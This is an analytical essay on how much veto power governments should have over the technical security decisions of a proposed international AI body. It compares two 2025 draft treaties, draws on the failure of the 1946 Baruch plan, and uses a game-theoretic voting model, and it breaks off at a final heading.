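# Vetoes for Member States over the Technical Security Decisions of an International AI Body

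## What an international AI security body decides and what a veto does

An international AI security body is a proposed organisation through which governments would jointly limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Its staff would track computing chips, inspect data centres and order work to stop if they saw a serious danger. No such body exists yet. The literature review *International AI Institutions* counted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, including bodies that would enforce restrictions, and listed the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open design question.

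A veto is the power of one government to stop a decision that all the others support. It matters most for technical security decisions, which experts make on technical grounds to prevent serious harm from AI.

### A council above, experts below

Most designs borrow a two-level structure from arms control. An executive council of governments appoints a director-general, sets policy and oversees the work. Below it, the director-general leads a technical body of expert staff who do the measuring and inspecting. Larger organisations often add a conference of all members, which meets about once a year to elect the council and adopt the budget. If Anyone Builds It's draft agreement is one of two from 2025, and the notes to its governance clause, *Article III*, cite two working examples: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty has 193 members, and the International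 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to military use.

Governments hand this work to experts partly because a committee of ambassadors could not sift through so much data. The IAEA gathers over a million pieces of data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for monitoring AI chips. It is the other 2025 draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a halt to work on AI that would far surpass humans at every mental task. Another reason is distrust between governments. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so each needs evidence beyond the other's assurances.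 Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, also warns that governments may have to rely on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies.

International technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were among the first organisations to stop requiring every state to agree, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note. Unanimity was impractical for them, and their remit was narrow enough that states did not mind losing the veto. Their delegates also tended to be technical experts, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. An AI security body would also have technical experts, but its remit would probably be broader, since its decisions would involve military and commercial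 secrets.

### The decisions at issue

Six kinds of decision come up repeatedly. All six appear in the draft by Scher and colleagues; the particular cases below are illustrations.

- Moving a compute threshold, which is a limit on the computation that a developer may use to train an AI model. New methods make small training runs more powerful, so the technical body cuts the limit to a third.
- Redefining restricted research. Engineers discover how to train AI efficiently on consumer hardware, and the technical body adds that line of work to the research that members must prohibit.
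- Changing the size of chip cluster that members must monitor. The largest cluster that may run without monitoring drops from 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to 8.
- Ordering an inspection. One member suspects another of running an undeclared data centre and requests a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Under the draft, the host country has 24 hours to open the site.
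- Pausing a training run. Monitors test a partly trained model, find that it can break into well-defended computer networks, and tell the developer to stop until they judge it safe to go on.
- Granting an exemption. A group of hospitals wants to train a medical model above the limit, and the director-general allows it under supervision.

An international AI security body can tighten the limits on AI development by lowering a threshold or pausing a run, or loosen them by raising a threshold or granting an exemption. A veto clause that covers "any decision" applies to both kinds, which the drafter may not intend.

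### Why the numbers keep moving

Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and the total for a training run is roughly the combined speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. An H100 at its full rated speed performs 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to reach $10^{24}$.

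Those two totals are the main thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs alone. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other plans that would reserve all training above a threshold for a joint international laboratory. One sets the threshold at $10^{23}$ FLOP and the other at $10^{24}$.

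Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips. So computation stands in for danger, and it becomes a worse stand-in every year. On the historical trend that they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year as training methods improve. If a capability takes $C$ FLOP today, then after $t$ years it takes

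$$\frac{C}{3^{t}}.$$

A capability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach on the day governments sign would take about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ a year later and $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ the year after. In a little over four years it would take $10^{22}$, and developers could reach it without telling anyone. After one year, a fixed limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that took $3 \times 10^{24}$ at signing. That is the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

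The limit on unmonitored clusters ages in the same way. Sixteen H100s would need two years for a $10^{24}$ run at the start, eight months for an equally capable model one year on, and under three months a year after that. (Real training never reaches the chips' full rated speed, so the true times would be longer, but they would shrink at the same rate.)

Progress is also less steady than an average suggests. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues quote. Their draft restricts research on training methods partly for this reason. If the restriction held, the thresholds would become outdated more slowly, but they would still need revising. If a government blocks a revision while methods are improving, the limit becomes more permissive even though the number stays the same.

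### One proposal under four rules

Suppose that a council of five governments, A to E, votes on cutting the training ceiling from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

Under a simple majority, the proposal needs more than half the votes, which is three in this council of five. A qualified majority is a higher share, commonly two thirds or three quarters. Both round up to four votes here, but in a council of fifteen they would be ten and twelve.

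Consensus means that the proposal passes only if no member objects. A government that dislikes the proposal can let it pass by staying silent, but any member can block it by objecting, so every member holds a veto. A treaty can also combine a majority rule with vetoes for a few named members. The UN Security Council, for example, requires nine votes out of fifteen and gives each of its five permanent members a veto.

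| Rule | E alone objects | D and E object | A alone objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Qualified majority (two thirds or three quarters) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Simple majority, with vetoes for A and B only | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under the qualified majority, D and E can block the cut together but not alone, so they form a blocking minority and neither holds a veto. When votes are weighted, a single member can have enough votes to form a blocking minority by itself. At the International Monetary Fund, larger economies have more votes, and amendments need 85 percent of the total. The United States is the only country with a large enough share to block an amendment alone, which Forethought counts as an effective veto.

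Drafters can easily overlook the effect of abstentions. If D and E abstain, a majority of the members present and voting is two, while a majority of all members is still three, so the choice of phrase can decide a close vote.

### Blocking a start and undoing a decision

Two treaties can both give E a veto and produce quite different results if their default outcomes differ. The default outcome is whatever holds if the council reaches no decision.

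In one version, the experts can only recommend the lower ceiling, and the ceiling stays at $10^{24}$ FLOP until all five governments on the council agree to change it. This gives E a veto over starting an action. E may not even have to vote no, since it can delay the decision by asking for another study.

In the other version, the director-general can lower the ceiling at once, and any member can then veto the change. The new ceiling binds developers from the first day and stays in force unless E objects to a measure that the experts have just declared necessary. E has as much formal power as before, but it will probably use it less often because delay no longer helps it. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of veto.

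Some decisions are easier to undo than others. If E strikes down a lower ceiling or a pause after two weeks, E's developers have lost two weeks. No later vote can take back what inspectors saw, so a government that wants to keep a site secret needs its veto before they arrive. Exemptions are also hard to reverse, and everyone else bears the risk, because people can copy a dangerous model once a developer has finished training it.

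### What each side of the bargain gives up

Experts can act within days because they see the measurements first and don't need instructions from their governments. But they are unelected, and their decisions could shut down a profitable industry or bring foreign inspectors into a sensitive data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that verification might leak sensitive information. Governments represent the national interests that such costs and leaks would harm, but they can be slow, and a government that asks for more evidence may be stalling to help one of its own companies.

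In 2014 work summarised by Forethought, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough states to agree. Exploitation costs are the harm states suffer when others outvote them. Each step from simple majority towards unanimity raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. For an AI security body, decision costs would include any harm developers caused while the council was deliberating.

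In a survey of people who work at international organisations, which Forethought also reports, respondents rated organisations with independent expert staffs as better at solving problems, and those with consensus rules as worse. These ratings are opinions rather than measured results, but they come from people who work under the rules. States nevertheless keep choosing vetoes when security is at stake. A dataset of roughly 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 shows that unanimity is more common in small organisations and in those that deal with security. An AI security body run by a handful of powerful states would fit both descriptions.

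### The position in December 2026

No global body has binding power over any of these decisions. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should work towards a framework with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

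Governments disagree about whether to go further. In September, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when AI crosses a dangerous level of capability. Komaitis has doubts about a single overseer and would rather build up many connected centres of expertise, modelled on the bodies that run the internet. Also in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Even a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI divided a UN committee, which approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance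 draft after divided vote*, 2026).

Instead, there is a UN scientific panel and a yearly UN dialogue, which Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged "mostly powerless". In July 2026, 29 countries also agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

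## Two draft agreements and how a decision passes through each

The two 2025 drafts share most of their limits and much of their wording, but they differ on who can overrule the experts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September as a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no government a veto over technical security decisions. The November draft, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the United States and China each a veto.

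Neither text is a finished treaty. The September draft admits that it was not written by experts in international law and that many of its numbers are guesses. A professional drafter could fix most of the gaps in the wording, some with only a few words.

### September: fifteen seats and a majority vote

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical body. The council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote, so the permanent members don't have the veto they hold at the UN.

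Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the director-general takes two thirds. A valid vote requires a quorum of ten members. When the director-general proposes a change to a technical limit, the council first seeks consensus. If there is no consensus after 24 hours, the council votes, and a tie counts as a rejection.

Exemptions are harder to get than changes to the limits themselves. The council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt a medical model from the training ceiling, but only a simple majority to raise the ceiling for everyone. Eight governments would therefore be too few to exempt one hospital's project, which takes ten votes, but they could allow every developer to train larger models if the director-general proposed it.

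Every party, including those with no seat on the council, can still veto amendments. The main text changes only if every party accepts the change, and even an amendment that the council recommends fails if one party rejects it within 90 days. Changes to the voting procedures count as amendments, so a government that signs without a veto over decisions cannot get one later unless all the others agree.

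### November: two seats and two vetoes

The executive council in the November draft starts with two members, the United States and China. Other countries can join the agreement, and the council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote.

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions and gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, including those made under powers the council has delegated to it. Amendments need only the council's consensus, so most parties can't block them because they aren't on the council. The draft without a council veto, by contrast, gives every party a veto over amendments.

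| Decision | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Change a compute threshold, the monitored cluster size or the research boundary | Majority of the council | Either member can block |
| Approve a training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | The agency, with silence for 30 days counting as approval | Inspectors from both countries, in writing |
| Pause a training run | The agency | The technical body, but either member can veto |
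| Grant an exemption | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, but either member can veto |
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Appoint the director-general | Two thirds of the council | Both members |
| Amend the agreement | Any party can block | Both members |

### One emergency cut under both drafts

Suppose the technical body learns of a much more efficient training method, and the director-general lowers the training ceiling from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP the same day. Both drafts allow this, in nearly the same clause. The director-general may immediately change a compute threshold, the size of cluster that members must monitor, or the boundary of restricted research, if the matter is urgent and "inaction poses a security risk". The change binds developers for thirty days, after which the ceiling goes back to $10^{24}$ unless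 the council has approved the change.

Under the September draft, eight votes save the cut if all fifteen members vote. Fewer may be enough, because the clause asks for a majority of members "present and voting". If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has no definition of that phrase. Other treaties do define it: under *Article XVII* of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, only governments that vote yes or no count. If the same meaning applied here, and $p$ members attended and $a$ of them abstained, the cut would need

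$$\left\lfloor \frac{p-a}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

votes, where the brackets mean rounding down and $p$ must be at least ten.

| Members present | Abstaining | Votes that save the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | Any number | No valid vote |

The last row contains a loophole. If all fifteen members vote, eight must vote no to defeat the cut, but six can block it by not attending. The council then has no quorum and can't vote, so the cut lapses on day 30. The five permanent members would need only one elected member to join them, since the ten elected members are exactly enough for a quorum. A drafter could close the loophole by setting a lower quorum for a second meeting.

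Under the November draft, the cut needs both council members' votes. If China objects, the cut lapses after thirty days, even if every other country in the coalition supports it. Under the September draft, China would lose the same vote fourteen to one. If the November council grew to five members, all five would have to approve.

The objecting government may not have to do anything. Scher and colleagues dropped the 24-hour deadline along with the majority vote and set no date by which the council must meet, so a government that wants the old ceiling back can stall until day 30. Their draft also sets no quorum and does not define consensus. If consensus means that nobody objects, then China could stay away from the meeting and the United States could approve the cut alone. China would presumably dispute that, and nothing in the draft would resolve the dispute.

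Both drafts also lack a rule for training runs already in progress. Suppose a developer has lawfully used $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP when the ceiling falls to $3 \times 10^{23}$. A government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The developer could suddenly lose weeks of work, so it would have a strong reason to lobby its government against the cut. A drafter could let approved runs finish, but that would also protect a run that had prompted the emergency.

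The emergency clause can also be used to loosen limits. A director-general who thought that defenders urgently needed a stronger model to find software flaws could use it to raise the ceiling for thirty days. In that time, about 1,200 H100 chips at full rated speed could complete a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the normal ceiling. The model would still exist after the old limit returned. (In the November draft, inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run first.) Adding the word "stricter" to the clause would prevent this.

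### Why Scher and colleagues chose a small council

The main reason is the power of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues regard them as the two countries no agreement could work without, and want the council to reflect that. They also expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Abecassis, a co-author, has since compared the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have sometimes formed against a common threat.

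They also argue that the agreement can respond and adapt more easily if fewer governments have to approve a change. They say their structure lets the technical body make decisions rapidly, though any council member can veto them.

Speed is a better argument for a small council than for a veto. Two governments can meet sooner than fifteen, and they need only two yes votes instead of eight. But any eight members of the September council can approve a decision, while the November council needs both the United States and China. If those two disagree, the November council cannot decide, whereas the September council would vote the next day. The emergency clause makes the technical body fast, and both drafts have it.

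Scher and colleagues also defend consensus in their notes on amendments, arguing that the agreement can resist short-term pressure to relax a threshold or weaken a provision because the council must agree unanimously to do so. This is true, but the same rule also makes the limits harder to tighten, and a fixed ceiling becomes looser in effect as training methods improve. They also worry that overzealous people could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit to the public. A veto would guard against that, but so would the September draft's majority vote.

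### Vetoes that work in opposite directions

A veto in the November draft can make the rules stricter as well as looser. Under Article IV, nobody may start a training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP until inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing. The inspectors must be on site, and those from either country can refuse or demand changes. The rule covers the whole coalition, so a French laboratory that wanted to train a model with $10^{23}$ FLOP would need approval from both. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties work in a similar way, since they need the council's consensus.

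The September draft is more lenient towards developers. The agency reviews the code and data for a training run, and if it hasn't replied after thirty days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, but the government concerned may appeal to the council.

So under Article IV either country can stop a training run before it starts, while under Article III either can undo a stricter limit. The two powers interact. Suppose again that China refuses to approve the cut, and the ceiling returns to $10^{24}$ FLOP. American inspectors can still turn down every run above $3 \times 10^{23}$. If the United States is willing to approve runs up to $u$ FLOP and China up to $c$, the largest run that can begin is

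$$\min(10^{24},\, u,\, c),$$

as long as both are willing to go above $10^{22}$. The stricter government effectively sets the ceiling for everyone, whatever happens in the council.

If American inspectors used this power to turn down Chinese runs, China could retaliate against American ones, and the two countries might block all training above $10^{22}$ FLOP. A government that wanted a complete halt might be happy with that result, but one that only wanted a slightly lower ceiling would not. Because the inspectors don't have to give reasons, it is hard to tell a safety objection from a commercial one.

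The Article III veto on tighter limits matters least for the largest training runs, which inspectors can see, and most for small ones that nobody monitors. Suppose new methods make runs of $10^{22}$ FLOP dangerous, and the director-general lowers the monitoring threshold to $3 \times 10^{21}$. If one member objects, after thirty days developers can again train models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP without telling anyone. One member's objection can also reverse tighter rules on the size of unmonitored chip clusters and on restricted research.

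Pauses are also a problem, because the inspectors approve a run before it begins and have no stated power to withdraw their approval afterwards. Once the run has started, a pause requires a decision by the technical body. If monitors found a dangerous ability in a half-trained Chinese model, China could apparently veto that decision, and the American inspectors couldn't take back their approval. They could protect themselves by insisting from the start that the run stop at set points for fresh approval, but it would be simpler for the treaty to let either country's inspectors withdraw their approval at any time.

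### Does an ordinary change need approval?

MIRI doesn't seem to have changed this wording since 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide from May 2026, has the same consensus rule, vetoes, thirty-day clause and double approval of training runs, and adds that the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China. The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the argument for a small council but omits the clauses and refers readers to the longer paper. MIRI's latest posts, from early December, don't announce a new draft. Public discussion has mostly been about the ban on research, the length of the halt and the terms of withdrawal, and there seems to be no detailed published criticism of the veto clause.

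One of the larger gaps concerns non-emergency changes. Under Article III of the November draft, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but under Article XIV it "may change" them, subject to the council's veto. If Article III governs, a lower ceiling has no effect until both governments approve it, whereas if Article XIV governs, the ceiling takes effect and stands until one of them vetoes it.

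MIRI appears to favour the reading under which the change stands unless vetoed, since the guide describes the technical body as updating most definitions subject to a veto. On that reading, however, a director-general would have little reason to declare an emergency, because an emergency cut would lapse after thirty days without approval, while an ordinary cut would need no approval. The emergency clause makes more sense if ordinary changes must wait for approval. The September draft avoids the problem because its Article XIV expressly requires a majority vote of the council.

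In September, the technical body could adjust Article VIII, which restricts research. In November, Article VIII is missing from the lists of adjustable articles in both Article III and Article XIV. The omission is probably a mistake, because the emergency clause still covers Article VIII, and Article VIII itself refers to "the process described in Article III". Still, a government that disliked a new research ban could argue that the technical body may change the boundary only in an emergency.

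### Can a veto strike within the thirty days?

The November text supports both answers. It gives each council member "veto power over decisions by the CTB" (the Coalition Technical Body), with no waiting period. On one reading, lowering the ceiling is a CTB decision because the director-general heads the CTB, so China could cancel the cut within an hour. Scher and colleagues' comment that rapid decisions must survive a veto fits this reading, as does MIRI's later phrase "up to thirty days", which allows for a change that ends early.

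But the emergency clause provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and it mentions the veto only for the period after that. Lawyers usually prefer a specific rule to a general one when the two conflict. An immediate veto would also defeat the purpose of the clause, which is to let the director-general act before governments have agreed. The better reading is probably that a veto cannot end the changes within the thirty days, though a government facing an expensive shutdown would have a respectable argument that it can.

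The September draft has a milder form of the same problem. If the council meets on the first day and rejects the cut on the second, the cut might end at once or run for its full thirty days. But no single government could force that outcome.

### Can the director-general reissue the change on day 31?

Neither draft forbids the director-general from letting the cut lapse and announcing it again the next morning, or from setting the ceiling at $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and calling it a new change. If the danger remains, inaction still poses a security risk, so the condition for an emergency change is still met. Thirteen such changes in a row would cover a year without the council's approval.

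A government could reply that the clause requires approval for any change that lasts beyond thirty days, and that reissuing the same change evades that requirement. A court might agree, but neither draft sets one up. The council would have to settle the question itself or dismiss the director-general. Under the September draft, ten of the fifteen members could dismiss the director-general. Under the November draft, dismissal appears to need consensus, so a member that liked the stricter ceiling could block a dismissal sought by one that did not.

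What the November clause does depends on the answers to both questions.

| | Director-general may reissue | Director-general may not reissue |
|---|---|---|
| Veto can strike at once | One member can cancel each new version on the day it appears | One member can end the change on the first day |
| Veto must wait thirty days | The experts can keep the stricter limit indefinitely | The stricter limit lasts thirty days, and then both members must agree |

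Scher and colleagues probably intended the bottom-right cell, where the experts get a guaranteed month before the governments take over. To secure this, the wording would also need to bar any veto of an emergency change during its first thirty days and bar the director-general from repeating substantially the same change without new evidence. The exception for new evidence matters because the danger might turn out to be worse than it first appeared.

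### Can a member block an inspection of itself?

Under Article X of the November draft, a challenge inspection requires the consensus of the executive council, and no rule excludes a suspected member from the decision. If China asks to inspect a site in Nevada, the United States can therefore block the inspection. Inspectors would still have continuous access to the data centres that each country had declared, so the veto protects undeclared sites, which challenge inspections are meant to examine.

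Article XI offers another route, but an accused member could probably block that too. A country with a concern can demand an explanation within five days. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because digital developments spread so quickly, and the November draft keeps the shorter deadline. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the country, it can go to the council, which may call for sanctions or make the offender give up hardware once it finds a violation. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but the finding probably needs consensus, which would let the accused member block it. This is uncertain because nobody has defined a "proactive" decision. If judging a violation counts as reactive, the draft has no voting rule for it.

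The other side cannot change the rule either. Article XIV requires consensus for amendments, so a member that wanted to keep its protection could veto a proposal to remove it.

In the September draft, a suspected council member has one vote in fifteen and can't stop an inspection alone, but it may be able to obstruct one by rejecting the inspectors. Both drafts require the inspected country to approve each inspector, and neither sets a deadline for doing so or a penalty for rejecting everyone. A country with no seat on the council could also obstruct an inspection this way. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments had to agree to them in advance and couldn't remove names once a request had arrived.

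A blocked inspection could also be dangerous. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a serious violation to respond, without the council's permission, with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that countries would wait for a ruling before acting, but countries would have no reason to wait if the suspect could block the ruling. The council reviews such actions afterwards, but a country that carried out a strike could presumably veto a finding against itself.

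The obvious fix is to exclude a suspected member from the vote. That would leave fourteen governments to judge the request on a council of fifteen, but only the accuser on a council of two. Each of the two countries could then inspect the other whenever it liked, up to the draft's limit of twenty inspections a year. Rivals might accept that, since each would gain the same right. But while the council has only two members, the drafter must choose between allowing inspection on demand and letting a suspect refuse inspection.

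## Why states ask for a veto, and what happened when one was refused in 1946

Governments that want a veto over technical security decisions usually argue that decisions that bind a country should be made by people who answer to it. This argument from representation has four premises.

1. Only a state's own consent can bind it.
2. Powerful states will not join a body that can act against their vital interests.
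3. Experts have no mandate to impose large economic or military costs.
4. Strong states can obstruct a decision anyway, so a formal veto only records a power they already have.

If all four premises hold, a treaty should let each government, or at least each powerful one, block the experts' decisions. A hard test of these premises came in 1946, when the United States proposed an international atomic agency and insisted that no government could veto punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Historians still disagree about how much the missing veto contributed to the failure.

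### Consenting to a decision or to a procedure

The premise about consent is true, but a state can consent in two ways. It can approve each decision separately, or it can sign a treaty that lets a majority decide. Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the American delegation in 1946, thought that signing was enough. He argued that nations give up some sovereignty in every treaty, but that they sign "of their own free will and to their common advantage". A study for the US Congress from the early 1970s quotes his speech and adds that a sovereign nation can also withdraw.

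A harder problem is that a government ratifying a training ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP knows what it is giving up that day, but not what it will be giving up after the experts have cut the ceiling three times. The sociologist Edward Shils described in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* how Baruch tried to meet a similar objection by dividing violations into two groups. Nobody could veto the punishment for violations that governments had foreseen and agreed on. Violations they couldn't define in advance would go to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members would keep their vetoes.

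The French and Canadian delegates were unimpressed, but the idea suits numerical limits better than it suited atomic crimes. A treaty could let the experts lower the ceiling as far as $10^{23}$ FLOP and require new consent to go below that. Every party would then have agreed in advance to every figure in the range. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a tenfold range would last just over two years.

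### What powerful states will join

American behaviour supports the premise about powerful states. When governments negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, American officials could see that a veto would paralyse the Security Council just when the great powers disagreed, and their experts worked at length on ways to override a permanent member. The US Congress study quotes the scholar Ruth Russell on why they gave up. The administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent, and it assumed that Congress wouldn't either. The Soviet Union felt at least as strongly. According to Bertrand Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*, the veto had been a major condition of its joining the UN. (Goldschmidt was scientific adviser to the French delegation in the atomic talks.)

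A government can call almost anything a vital interest, and the veto it requires before joining may be narrower than the one it first demands. On 30 December 1946, as Peter Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko called it "indisputable" that atomic inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Gromyko still demanded a veto over punishment. A drafter who had granted a veto over everything in June would have conceded more than the Soviet Union was demanding by December.

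### Experts and their mandate

The scientists behind the American plan accepted that some decisions were not theirs to make. James Conant, a chemist who had helped direct wartime research, told them at the start that penalties were a matter for the Security Council. One of them later said it would be presumptuous for technical consultants to advise on such a political subject. In 1947 the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the negotiations, proposed an agency that would own nuclear fuel and run the dangerous plants. The Commission similarly left governments to decide in the treaty how to distribute plants and stockpiles among countries, because that affected the military balance.

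This is a good argument for political control of experts, but a majority vote also provides that control. Under the September draft, fifteen governments decide whether a lower ceiling stays in force. A government that loses the vote can object that its citizens never agreed, but this repeats the argument about consent.

Confining experts to technical questions is also difficult. In his speech presenting the plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for constant review of the line between dangerous and harmless atomic work, since new discoveries might move it. Whoever moved that line would also decide which plants a country could run itself. An AI body would face the same difficulty in deciding which research to restrict.

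Experts can also be wrong about where the line belongs. The American consultants hoped that countries could safely run some plants with "denatured" fuel, which they thought would be unsuitable for bombs. The US Congress study notes that nobody had demonstrated this in practice 25 years later. (Whether a veto catches more errors than it causes is a separate matter.)

### Power with and without a veto clause

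General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, said that using military sanctions against a great power meant war, whether that power resisted by force or by casting a veto. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, agreed in private. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department document from November 1946, John Ross recorded Acheson as saying that no marshal or sheriff could enforce a treaty against the Soviet Union. If the Soviets broke one, he said, the world would divide into two blocs and there would be war, with or without the treaty.

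If they were right, banning the veto on punishment gained the United States very little. But their argument is much weaker for everyday decisions. Suppose an AI council votes to lower the training ceiling and China refuses to comply. Without a veto, China is openly breaking the agreement, and other members can respond with sanctions. If China can veto the change, it has broken nothing, and the old ceiling stays in place for every country. China could ignore the rule at home either way, but a formal veto also stops the rule from binding anyone else.

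The premise also applies only to states strong enough to resist. It might justify vetoes for two or five governments, but not a consensus rule in a council of fifteen.

### When unanimity is the best available rule

A stronger case for the veto comes from economics. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2006), Maggi and Morelli asked which voting rule works best when no court or police force can make members obey. They assume that governments act in their own interest and don't value sovereignty for its own sake.

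The model has $N$ members, who face a series of proposals to change the status quo. A change works only if every member carries it out, and each member then gains $B$. Carrying it out costs $\theta_L$ for a member that favours the change and $\theta_H$ for one that opposes it, where $\theta_L < B < \theta_H$. Each member knows only its own cost, and no member knows in advance whether it will favour or oppose future changes.

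If someone could enforce the result, the members should act whenever their total gain exceeds their total cost. That happens when the number of yes votes reaches

$$q^* = \left\lceil \frac{\theta_H - B}{\theta_H - \theta_L}\,N \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Maggi and Morelli concentrate on cases where $q^*$ is a majority short of unanimity. Members lose when the others outvote them, but they gain on average over many votes.

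Without enforcement, an outvoted member can refuse to act and save $\theta_H - B$. The others can punish it only by ending cooperation, which costs it everything it expected from future votes. Majority voting therefore survives only if

$$\theta_H - B \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U(q^*).$$

$U(q^*)$ is the average gain per member from each future decision. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives the next decision compared with the present one. The condition means that what a government saves by defying one vote must not exceed what it expects to gain by staying in. If it fails, unanimity is the best rule, because no government then has to do something it opposes.

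Suppose, for illustration, that five governments vote on AI limits, with $B = 1$, $\theta_L = 0.4$ and $\theta_H = 1.7$. If decisions can be enforced, the best rule is three votes out of five. If each government is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, majority voting gives each an average gain of about 0.097 per decision, five times the 0.019 or so that unanimity gives. But an outvoted government avoids a loss of 0.7 by cheating, so majority voting lasts only if $\delta$ is at least 0.88. Below that, the five are better off with vetoes, even though they will rarely all agree.

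Requiring four votes instead of three wouldn't help, because one government could still lose the vote and would save the same 0.7 by refusing. In this model, a supermajority short of unanimity does nothing to stop cheating, which is a problem for drafters who see two thirds or three quarters as a compromise.

Majority voting is easier to sustain when members have similar interests, because they gain more from cooperation and so have more to lose by cheating. This holds even though governments that agree have little need to outvote one another. In the example, the required $\delta$ falls from 0.88 towards 0.70 as the five governments' interests converge. Rivalry between the United States and China makes majority voting harder to sustain.

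Maggi and Morelli also consider an organisation that handles both high-stakes and low-stakes issues. For middling values of $\delta$, the best arrangement is unanimity for the high-stakes issues and majority voting for the rest. They compare this with the European Union, which decides most issues by majority but foreign and security policy by unanimity. They call the low-stakes issues "technical", which could mislead someone drafting an AI treaty, because a technical decision such as lowering a compute threshold could shut down a company's largest project. In the model, the stakes depend on how much a government would gain by disobeying, however technical the reasons for the decision.

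The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that doing nothing always has the same value, whereas a fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year. Growing danger raises the benefit $B$ of a tighter limit, which weakens the temptation to cheat and favours majority voting, provided that governments agree about the danger. The second is that all members start out equal. In their conclusion, Maggi and Morelli offer an unproven intuition that powerful countries are harder to punish because they lose less when an organisation breaks up, so the best system might give vetoes only to them.

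### How Washington came to demand a ban on the veto

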